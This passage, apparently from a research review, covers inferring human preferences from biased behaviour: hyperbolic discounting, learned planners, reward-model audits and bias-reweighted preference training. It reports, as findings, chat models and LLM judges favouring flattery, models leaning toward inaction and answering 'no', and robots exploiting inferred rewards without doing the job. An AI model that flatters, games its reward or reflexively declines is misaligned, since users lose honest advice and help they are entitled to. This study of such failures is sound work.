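Evans and colleagues designed a learner that infers preferences, beliefs and discounting together. It uses a large set of possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant in a small town, which restaurants they believe are open, how noisy their choices are, and whether and how steeply they discount. Those who discount are either naive or sophisticated. The learner calculates how likely each of these people would be to take the observed route, then updates the probability that each is the person being observed.

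In one scenario, a woman going out for lunch walks past the turning for a doughnut shop and heads for a vegetarian café, but just before reaching it she goes into a second branch of the doughnut shop. The first branch was closer if she wanted a doughnut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café. Her route is inefficient either way, so a learner that allows only for random errors has to conclude that her choices are very noisy.

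Hyperbolic discounting explains her choices better. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her, the café is worth v, and a reward d steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + d). The first doughnut shop is 5 steps from her starting point and the café is 8. She sets off for the café if v/9 is more than 10/6, which means v is above 15. When she is three steps from the café, the second doughnut shop is one step away, and she gives in if 10/2 is more than v/4, which means v is below 20. So if she is naive and her choices contain little noise, the café must be worth between 15 and 20 to her, even though she ate a doughnut.

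A sophisticated woman who valued the café at 19 would foresee this. If a 10-step route avoided the second shop, she would take it, because 19/11 is slightly more than 10/6. But she might also have taken that route to reach a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The learner keeps both explanations until it has evidence about what she knew.

In the scenario closest to pooling, the same person has lunch three times. She eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by the long route. A learner that assumes her preferences are consistent over time infers that she prefers doughnuts. The learner that Evans and colleagues built, which allows for time inconsistency, assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour.

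When 50 people saw the same three lunches, 54% said the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. Two other experiments give better evidence that people reason in this way. In one, 120 people who had already seen her choose the café twice rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her next trip. In the other, 71 people hadn't seen any earlier choices and didn't know what she believed. Their explanations more often involved false beliefs or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other, and the learner also ranked these explanations above temptation.

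Human judges might share the learner's mistakes, so their agreement with it doesn't show that it is right. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a different standard. Their learner also had a large advantage because hyperbolic discounting was on its list of possible explanations.

### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could discover a bias without such a list. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also either gave the learner the rewards for some tasks or assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

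The planner is a *value iteration network*. Ordinary value iteration finds the value of each square on a map by repeatedly adding the square's reward to the discounted value of the best square the agent can reach next. The network performs ten rounds of a similar calculation, but training determines how value spreads between squares, so the network can learn a particular demonstrator's planning mistakes. It takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a probability for each action in each square. A program can adjust either the network or the rewards in small steps until these probabilities match the demonstrator's behaviour.

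The known-rewards method has two steps:

1. Train the network on tasks with known rewards until it predicts what the demonstrator does in them.
2. Hold the network fixed, and adjust the rewards in each remaining task until the network predicts her behaviour there.

The optimal-start method needs no known rewards from her:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, calculate the best behaviour for each, and train the network to imitate it.
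2. Hold the network fixed, and infer a first set of rewards from the demonstrator's behaviour.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they predict her behaviour better.

The assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal affects only the starting point. The last step can move far from that point, but small adjustments tend to end at an explanation near it.

The tests used random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. The tests included six kinds of demonstrator: optimal, naive hyperbolic, sophisticated hyperbolic, myopic, overconfident (expecting moves to succeed more often than they do) and underconfident. Each was tested with and without Boltzmann noise, making 12 in total. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from each, with every demonstration giving a complete policy for one grid. The known-rewards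 method received the true rewards for 7,000 grids and inferred them for the other 1,000.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then used it without adapting it to the demonstrator. They also tried joint training from a random start, and an exact planning calculation in place of the network. They scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the overall averages from their appendix, along with averages for three groups of demonstrators.

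| Method | All 12 | Six without noise | Six with noise | Two noisy hyperbolic discounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% | 99% |
| Joint training, optimal start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 75% | 85% | 76% |
| Exact planning, no learned planner | 71.9% | 96% | 48% | 48% |
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87% | 47% | 52% |
| Joint training, random start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

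On average, both methods that learned the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but much of this advantage came from adapting to noise rather than to bias. When demonstrators were not noisy, assuming optimality worked as well as learning. Someone who knew only whether a demonstrator was noisy could have picked the better fixed assumption and averaged about 86%, nearly the same as the optimal-start method.

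Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters (last column). Known rewards raised the score from 76% to 99%, while the optimal-start method gained almost nothing over the Boltzmann assumption. But for noisy overconfident demonstrators, the known-rewards method scored 79%, compared with 84% for the Boltzmann assumption.

The scoring is also lenient. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality worked well without noise because the demonstrators usually reached the best square in the end. A learner that identifies this square can go there and stay, even if everything else it inferred is wrong. A bias that changes a demonstrator's route but not the destination therefore has little effect on the score.

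### Good predictions from useless rewards

The impossibility theorem gives reason to expect a score like 2.6%, because with a random start nothing favours the true explanation over the many others that fit the behaviour. A score near zero suggests that the learned rewards had no consistent relation to the true ones, or that the errors differed in direction between runs. If training had reliably found the negated explanation, with the planner and the rewards both reversed, the learner would have headed for the worst squares and scored far below zero. A version that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn, also from a random start, scored −3.9%.

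Yet joint training from a random start predicted behaviour better than any other method. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. The random-start learner was right 62–73% of the time, depending on the demonstrator, compared with 55–63% for the known-rewards method. It was the most accurate method for all 12 demonstrators. A developer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy, even on new maps, would have picked the one that had learned useless rewards.

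### The cost of approximate planning

A learned planner can adapt to a bias, but it plans less precisely than an exact calculation. For an optimal demonstrator without noise, exact planning recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, the known-rewards method 86.9% and the optimal-start method 88.5%. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the optimal-start method, but in the appendix that figure belongs to a version that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.)

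Exact planning also did better than either learned planner for every biased demonstrator without noise, although it did not account for their biases. It failed badly with some noisy demonstrators, scoring 9% for one that was otherwise optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning a planner would require better networks to be practical, and that until then learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

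The most important assumption for pooling is that each demonstrator has the same bias in every task. The simulation also guaranteed this, because the researchers programmed each demonstrator to have the same bias in all 8,000 grids. In Stango and Zinman's survey, people's errors about interest on loans barely predicted their errors on savings. A planner learned from one kind of financial decision might therefore correct for the wrong error in another.

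### When a bias reveals more than rationality

A bias can be useful to a learner that already knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the value-iteration calculation at a time, such as the discounting or the believed chance of success. They gave the learner the correct planner for each. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, every kind except loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, if the bias had the right strength.

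Their driving example shows why. A driver can merge between two cars or pass on the right by leaving the road. One who plans seven steps ahead merges no matter how much she cares about speed, so the learner can't infer that preference from her behaviour. One who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road if she cares a lot about speed and merges otherwise. The learner considered four possible reward functions and began by giving the true one a probability of 25%. That probability was still about 25% after the learner watched the far-sighted driver, but it typically rose to about 50% after the learner watched the short-sighted one.

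Only a learner with a suitable model can extract this information. A learner that treats the short-sighted driver as noisy may infer that she likes driving off the road. But the model doesn't have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that modeling the right type of bias was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, even with the wrong strength, which fits Hong and colleagues' more optimistic theorem. In one test, the learner modeled a simulated person with a short planning horizon as discounting the future steeply, and it still did better than if it had assumed only noise.

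Another suggestion is to teach people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more. The researcher would know about this bias, having asked for it, but people would still bring their own biases to the task.

### Fitting the amount of noise

A simpler approach keeps the Boltzmann rule and adjusts only β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the researchers first assigned each demonstrator four known reward functions and collected five responses for each. They chose the β that made these responses most probable, then used it to infer unknown rewards in small grids.

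In simulated demonstrations, this reduced the loss from acting on the inferred rewards when the demonstrator was myopic or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help when she was optimistic or pessimistic about her chances. For all these biases, a learner with the correct model often did much better than one with a fitted β.

Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose A is truly worth 1 point more than B, but the person picks B. Under the true rewards, the probability of that choice is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5. With the higher β, the learner nearly rules out the true rewards after one mistake, whereas a learner with a low β is more cautious.

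That caution only delays the damage from a shared error. In the earlier example, a confident tone leads people to pick the worse answer 73% of the time. At β = 1, a learner deciding whether the true gap is +1 or −1 typically reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer after about 15 of these choices. At β = 0.1, it needs about 150, which is still very few for a pooled dataset.

The simulations also tested whether a β fitted for one reward function suits another, which a learner that pools tasks would need. It did for myopia, but for optimism the best β varied a lot. A stable β and a close fit to behaviour still didn't guarantee that the learner would infer the reward function accurately. When the simulated person was extremely myopic, the Boltzmann rule matched her behaviour well, but it did so about equally well under nearly every candidate reward function, so the learner couldn't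 tell which was hers.

In a study of seven people, the researchers assigned the rewards, so they still knew the right answer. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which people gave through deliberately slippery controls, but not with comparisons between two routes, because people made few mistakes in those. The largest gain came when the learner could choose which kind of question to ask. With a fitted β, it could detect that someone's demonstrations were unreliable and ask for comparisons instead.

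### What work since 2025 has added

In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant needs to model a person's discounting as hyperbolic when it is. Their assistant can remind someone of a distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy, when a nearer distraction might tempt her. It is given her discount rate, k, in the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + kt), but can model her discounting as exponential instead, with a discount factor of 1/(1 + k).

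Suppose k = 1, the goal is worth 1 and is two steps away, and a distraction is available immediately. She gives the goal a weight of 1/3, while the exponential model gives it 1/4. If the distraction is worth 0.4, she will give in, as the exponential model predicts, so the assistant sends a reminder. If it is worth 0.3, she would choose the goal without help, but the exponential model predicts that she won't, so the assistant sends an unnecessary reminder. Moore and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, including that a reminder makes her fully patient, an assistant using this approximation never misses a necessary reminder.

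The simulations covered 1,000 random environments. When the assistant had to learn how the environment worked, the exponential model led to better decisions than the hyperbolic one, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately, but it was sensitive to errors in what the assistant had learned about the environment, and it missed more of the reminders people needed. When the assistant already knew the environment, the hyperbolic model did about as well as possible.

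Despite this result, a preference learner may still need to account for present bias. The assistant already knew which outcome was the goal and earned points for getting the person there. Moore and colleagues leave open whether a similar shortcut would work for inferring rewards. The gym example from Skalse and Abate suggests it might not, because a model that assumes exponential discounting can explain an unused membership as evidence that the person enjoys buying memberships.

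Schwarzer and colleagues used the same grids as Shah and colleagues but removed the learned planner. Their network takes a demonstrator's policy as input and outputs a map of her rewards. They trained it on 5,000 tasks with known rewards and used another 2,000 to select the best version. For every kind of demonstrator, it came close to the maximum score and matched or beat the known-rewards method. They think the improvement comes from avoiding the two-step process of learning an approximate planner and then working backwards through it. If so, the biases in those grids were not the main obstacle once some rewards were known.

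Other tests of the approach used simulated robot arms. In some tasks, the demonstrating arm reached for a point on the opposite side of the table from its goal. The network inferred the rewards almost perfectly because each goal led to a different mistake. It did worse when the arm often moved at random. In these tests, a consistent bias was easier to handle than noise because the network could learn to reverse it, whereas without known rewards, noise averages out and bias remains.

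This success required a lot of labelled data. For the hardest demonstrations, in which the arm circled a point opposite its goal, the network trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward labels each. A robot that then learned to reach for objects using the inferred rewards closed 93% of the distance to its goal, averaged over each attempt. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, it closed 50%. On the harder job of picking up an object and moving it, the figure fell from 78% to 2%. Robots also sometimes found ways to score highly on the inferred rewards without doing the job, particularly in situations the labels didn't cover.

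All these labels came from the simulator. Schwarzer and colleagues list learning from estimated rewards, such as those based on people's stated preferences, as an open problem. The problem is serious when the people who label the rewards make the same mistake as the demonstrators, because the network will then learn to reproduce it instead of reversing it.

Banerjee and colleagues take the opposite approach and infer a bias when the rewards are known. Their simulated drivers plan using only some of the objects on the road. They notice objects based partly on how much each one matters to the plan and partly on habit. For example, a driver from a warm place may tend to overlook ice. If the habit is moderate, she drives over a harmless patch but avoids one beside parked cars. If it is strong, she drives over both and may slide into a car.

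To test whether the habits could be recovered, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and recorded 125 trips by each. They could estimate a driver's tendency to overlook traffic cones well, but were less successful with parked cars. The penalty was 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits. Ordinary driving therefore gave little evidence of a tendency to overlook parked cars, even though that tendency could do the most damage.

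## Audits of preference data and trained language models

Nobody knows the true reward function behind the human comparisons that train chatbots, so researchers can't score a reward model against it as they can in a simulation. But they can change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and see how people and reward models respond. This helps show whether the comparisons contain systematic errors. It is harder to tell whether those errors cause trained models to behave as they do.

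### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that can make an answer look better without improving it: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each feature, they needed pairs of answers that differed in that feature and little else. They asked a language model to rewrite an answer with more of the feature. But rewriting can change other things, such as how smoothly the text reads. So they had the model rewrite that rewrite without the feature, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

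The researchers used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each flattery question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about scientific research, where a specific answer should be better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

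Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on a public collection of comparisons called Skywork. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate was about 13% for lists, 41% for flattery, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

The 39.4% rate of disagreement with the majority is not far below the 50% expected from random choice, but some of it may be noise, because three votes are an unreliable measure when two answers have nearly the same content. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of people prefer one version. A majority of three raters would pick that version only 65% of the time, so a model that always agreed with the wider population would still seem wrong in 35% of cases. This noise can't push such a model's expected rate above 50%, so the results for jargon and vagueness are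 the clearest evidence of a systematic difference between the reward models and people.

### Errors that raters share and errors that models add

People and reward models both prefer answers with lists. Reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The training data show the same preference. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time.

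For jargon, by contrast, the training sample was close to even, with the answer containing jargon winning 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the controlled pairs, the reward models favoured jargon much more than people did, and the gap for vagueness was similar. Across all five features, people were on average slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

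Part of this exaggeration follows from how a reward model works. Under the pairwise rule, a 54.4% share corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18 points for jargon. But a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores higher. The audit counts which answer scores higher and ignores the size of the difference, so a reward model could fit the raters' slight preference perfectly and still seem to have an extreme one. Training a chatbot to maximise the score would also encourage it to use jargon whenever it could.

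This doesn't explain why the reward models favor something that people dislike. One possible reason is that in ordinary training pairs, answers with technical terms may also contain more information. If a reward model can't separate the two properties, it may reward both. In that case the raters chose well, and the error arose in training the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers. If raters reject jargon when they notice it but are swayed by it when they don't, their original choices do contain an error.

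The audit can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures how far reward models depart from raters' choices, without testing whether those choices match the raters' own considered views. People may prefer lists because lists are easier to read, which would make the shared preference reasonable. The training labels are also an imperfect record of human judgment, because Skywork mixes human comparisons with pairs that language models generated or scored.

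Earlier work on sycophancy gives more direct evidence of a rater error. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In the controlled pairs, however, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. Raters may be more easily swayed by agreement with the user's views than by praise for the user's question.

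Developers also use chatbots instead of people to judge answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and the models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with these judges would have made this error worse.

### Raters under strain

Averaging over many raters removes an error only if the raters don't share it, and people who work under the same conditions may make the same errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress is one cause of shared errors, leading raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have not yet reported results.

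Their arithmetic shows how such an effect could pass through training. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If people would otherwise be evenly split, the comforting answer now wins 53% of the time, which adds 0.12 points to its score. Training a chatbot on these scores multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by

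exp(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. This assumes that training finds the ideal balance between score and penalty, and all the inputs are illustrative.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, their average is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts comparisons they held back from training. This test would miss the problem if the same strained raters made those comparisons.

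The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow as she sees more disturbing material. Testing this requires records that companies keep private, and researchers who had them would still need to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in her tasks. Public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions.

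A proposed first study, which outsiders could run, would compare three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B: one trained to imitate example answers, one that also had preference training, and one with a further stage that rewards answers a program can check. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times. The researchers would measure whether validation appears early and often when the user is in distress but remains rare for neutral questions.

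This would show whether their measures work, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused the pattern, because GPT-4o, not a person, rated the newly generated comparisons for Tulu's preference training. If the pattern appeared, it might have come from the people who rated GPT-4o's training data and so influenced its judgments, or it might have nothing to do with human raters.

### A preference for doing nothing

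The best-known evidence that chat training can produce a human-like bias comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They studied *omission bias*, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. It resembles status quo bias, since doing nothing often leaves things as they are.

In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative American sample and four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in the moral dilemmas, and were more altruistic than people in the other nine.

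Rewording a question can show how much inaction affects the answer. For example, someone who hates her job but helps many people through it could ask whether to quit or whether to stay. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing.

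Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same preference for inaction, and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. With everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, swapping a question for its opposite changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A user could therefore get opposite advice by asking "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?"

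To find the source of the biases, the final study described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat version, and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The pretrained model might have lacked them only because it answered inconsistently, but Centaur, which had learned to predict people's choices in experiments, didn't show them either. This makes it more likely that something specific to chat training caused the biases.

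Raters' own omission bias could be part of the cause, but it can't easily explain the tendency to say no, which people don't share. A better explanation for that tendency may be that raters, or the companies that instruct them, reward cautious answers. A person might think her friend should leave a job and still give a higher rating to a chatbot that advises against it. The comparisons would then teach the model how people judge advice, not what they would choose themselves.

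Language models' answers to moral questions are also sensitive to formatting. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that some earlier findings didn't hold up. Cheung and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem because they deliberately varied the wording and repeated the result with several sets of dilemmas.

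The *Knobe effect* is another moral bias, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that three open models acquired this bias during fine-tuning, and that replacing the activations in one critical layer with those of the pretrained model removed it.

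### Swapping the training data

In 2024, Itay Itzhak and colleagues reported that models trained to follow instructions often showed stronger cognitive biases than the pretrained models they came from. This suggested that the instruction data might be the source of the biases, but pretraining could have created tendencies that become visible only once a model learns to answer questions.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models' biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, using a method they call *cross-tuning*. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, giving 12 trained models. Models trained on the same instruction data should resemble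 each other if the biases come from that data, whereas biases from pretraining should make models with the same starting point similar.

They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the benchmark from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each test compares answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one with a feature that shouldn't matter. To test anchoring, for example, the neutral version asks a manager how much of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether she intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the answer moves in the direction the bias predicts for people.

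The pattern of biases followed pretraining more closely than instruction data. Across the 32 biases, the scores of two models with the same pretraining were on average 11% closer than those of two models with different pretraining. Sharing instruction data made scores only 4% closer. Pretraining also mattered more in models from other developers, based on Llama 2 and Mistral. But the models separated only weakly under either grouping. On a standard measure of separation with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

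This result is compatible with that of Cheung and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of one model before and after chat training, and found that the training brought out a bias. Itzhak and colleagues compared trained models with one another, and found that the biases training brings out depend on the starting model. Itzhak and colleagues' scores show both effects. On one test of *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After the original training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. After the swap, most models based on T5 were still biased in one direction and most of those based on OLMo in the other.

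Neither study isolates the effect of human comparison labels. Flan and Tulu-2 consist of example answers for a model to imitate, and Itzhak and colleagues did no preference training. The chat version of Llama had been through both imitation and preference training, so Cheung and colleagues can't say which one produced the preference for inaction. Even a study that isolated preference training would also have to vary the labels to show that raters' mistakes were the cause.

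Language models can pick up a bias from text without any preference labels. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstract of one of three scientific papers on loss aversion, then asked whether they would accept various coin tosses. The papers estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains, and the models' own loss aversion followed the estimate in the abstract they were given. They copied loss aversion even when the text described it as a bias.

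In another of their experiments, the models were given a prompt stating that people prefer 12 units of one currency to 11 of another that is worth exactly the same. Anyone who likes money would choose the 12, so the choice is almost no evidence of which currency people favour. The models still treated the first currency as the preferred one, which is the same kind of mistake a preference learner makes when it has a bad model of human choice. However, the models were responding to a prompt, and pretraining on similar text may work differently.

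### Time and risk in newer models

Several studies from 2026 measured biases related to time and risk in recent chat models. Their methods vary widely:

- *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to the choices that nine models made between gambles.
- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about smaller payments now and larger ones later.
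- Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of 12 models from an investment task.
- Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases.

| Tendency | Result in models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, gambles | Losses count 0.88–1.59 times as much as gains | Weaker (about 2 in people) |
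| Loss aversion, management scenarios | Leans against the usual direction | Reversed, but not reliably |
| Framing (gains or losses) | Answers move against the usual direction | Reversed |
| Anchoring | Strong | Same direction |
| Discount rate k, per day | 0.0016–0.0025 | Much lower (0.013 in people) |
| Risk aversion, investments | Present in all 12 models | Same direction |

The differences in patience are large. Under the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt), $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to a person with the typical human rate and $95 to a model with a rate of 0.0016. A low k suggests that these models have little present bias about hypothetical money, but every question offers a choice between money now and money later, so the answers can't be used to separate b from δ.

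If a model's answer changes when someone describes the same outcome as a gain instead of a loss, the model has a framing bias, even if its answer shifts in the opposite direction from the human bias. A reversed framing effect in an assistant could mislead a user as much as the human version.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models have stable attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster found that the models they tested rejected plainly worse options, but that the models' apparent preferences changed with the prompt. They also showed that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models kept a similar attitude across tasks as different as flying a drone and choosing investments. A single test of a model's attitude to risk may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act elsewhere, unless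 that model has been consistent in other tests.

None of these studies measured status quo bias directly. The closest is Kraishan's test of *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to continue a failing plan because of what one has already put into it. All seven models leaned against escalation, but the test had only five scenarios, too few to establish this reliably.

Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answer immediately and found that the reasoning models were slightly more biased on average, though the difference could easily be chance. Bias also didn't reliably fall as models used more reasoning, but the range tested was limited. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and GPT-5.1 about 118, even when the limit was 8,192. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering lowered anchoring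 in all five scenarios, although the effect is somewhat uncertain with so few scenarios.

These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the studies don't compare weak and strong models under otherwise equal conditions, so they don't support a simple claim that bias shrinks or grows with ability. The evidence is clearer that some of the models' biases are weaker than people's, some are reversed, and at least one, anchoring, is much the same.

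### Errors in choosing and errors in judging

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that language models predicted individual people's responses in psychology experiments less accurately after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The test used records of experiments with about 208,000 participants. Training should have had the opposite effect if human comparisons passed people's ordinary biases on to chatbots.

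The trained versions predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it rose from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Trained models tend to give less varied answers, which would make them worse at predicting variable human behaviour, but Binz and colleagues found that this didn't explain the whole effect.

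*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pretrained models with versions that had gone through further training, usually including preference training. The pretrained versions were better in 213 of 235 comparisons at predicting what people did in games with several rounds, such as bargaining, where people retaliate, return favours and learn from earlier rounds. But the versions with further training more often did better at predicting behaviour in one-round games, by about four to one, and choices between lotteries, by about two to one.

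Shapira and colleagues conclude that this training moves models towards what people approve of and away from what they do. This could explain why the trained models do better where people mostly follow the textbook answer. The conclusion also fits other evidence about preference labels. A rater who compares two answers about pensions isn't deciding how much to save, so her own present bias may hardly affect her choice. She is more likely to misjudge the text, for example by trusting a confident tone, or to favour cautious advice, and these are the errors that a reward model pools across prompts.

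The distinction isn't complete, because a rater may approve of advice that matches her own mistakes. If she underestimates how long projects take, she may prefer a chatbot's unrealistic schedule to an accurate one. Tests of how well models predict people also don't directly measure bias in the models' own decisions. Most of these before-and-after comparisons combine several kinds of training. Reasoning models, which showed the larger average effect in the study by Binz and colleagues, learn partly from problems with checkable answers. That training could make them less like people overall even if training on human comparisons made them more like people.

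## Training experiments that try to keep errors out of the learned reward

Audits of real preference data can't show for certain which of the raters' choices were errors, so Horter and colleagues planted the errors themselves. They took questions with a known right answer, marked a biased answer as preferred in most of the comparisons, and tested whether a model trained on those comparisons could still learn to answer correctly.

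Most of their questions came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, which they call CogBias. After leaving out stereotyping, they had about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. They reduced each question to two options, the least biased (counted as right) and the most biased. In the main experiment, each training question appeared four times, three times with the biased option preferred and once with the right one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to score well on it.

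### Weighting each comparison by how biased it looks

Ordinary training uses the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here D is the estimated probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. For CogBias, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a chosen answer with D = 0.3 gets β = logistic(3) ≈ 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets β = logistic(−3) ≈ 0.05. The penalty for each comparison is −log logistic(β × gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so a comparison with a small β has little influence on the scores.

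Horter and colleagues estimated D using a second language model, the judge, which was an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B. They showed it both answers, in both orders, and asked which was more biased.

The judge rates the answer the rater chose, because rating only the question doesn't work. If a question tempts most raters into an error, the label from a rater who avoided the error is especially useful, and a low weight for the whole question would discard that label. On a smaller dataset, a version that rated only the chosen answer was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for a version that rated only the question and 9.9% for ordinary training.

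### How a 75% majority becomes almost all of the behaviour

The untrained model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The table shows the trained models' accuracy.

| Biased labels for each right one | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every correct one, ordinary training left the model almost always wrong. The reward model fits those labels best when the biased answer scores ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than the correct one. That gap accurately reflects the 75% share of biased labels, but the next stage of training teaches the model to give whichever answer scores higher, which is the biased one on nearly every question. Under the formula from the example of strained raters, exp(gap/λ), a gap of 1.1 with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of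 the biased answer by about 59,000. A larger majority of biased labels can't make much difference after that, which would explain why three biased labels and five led to the same 1.8%.

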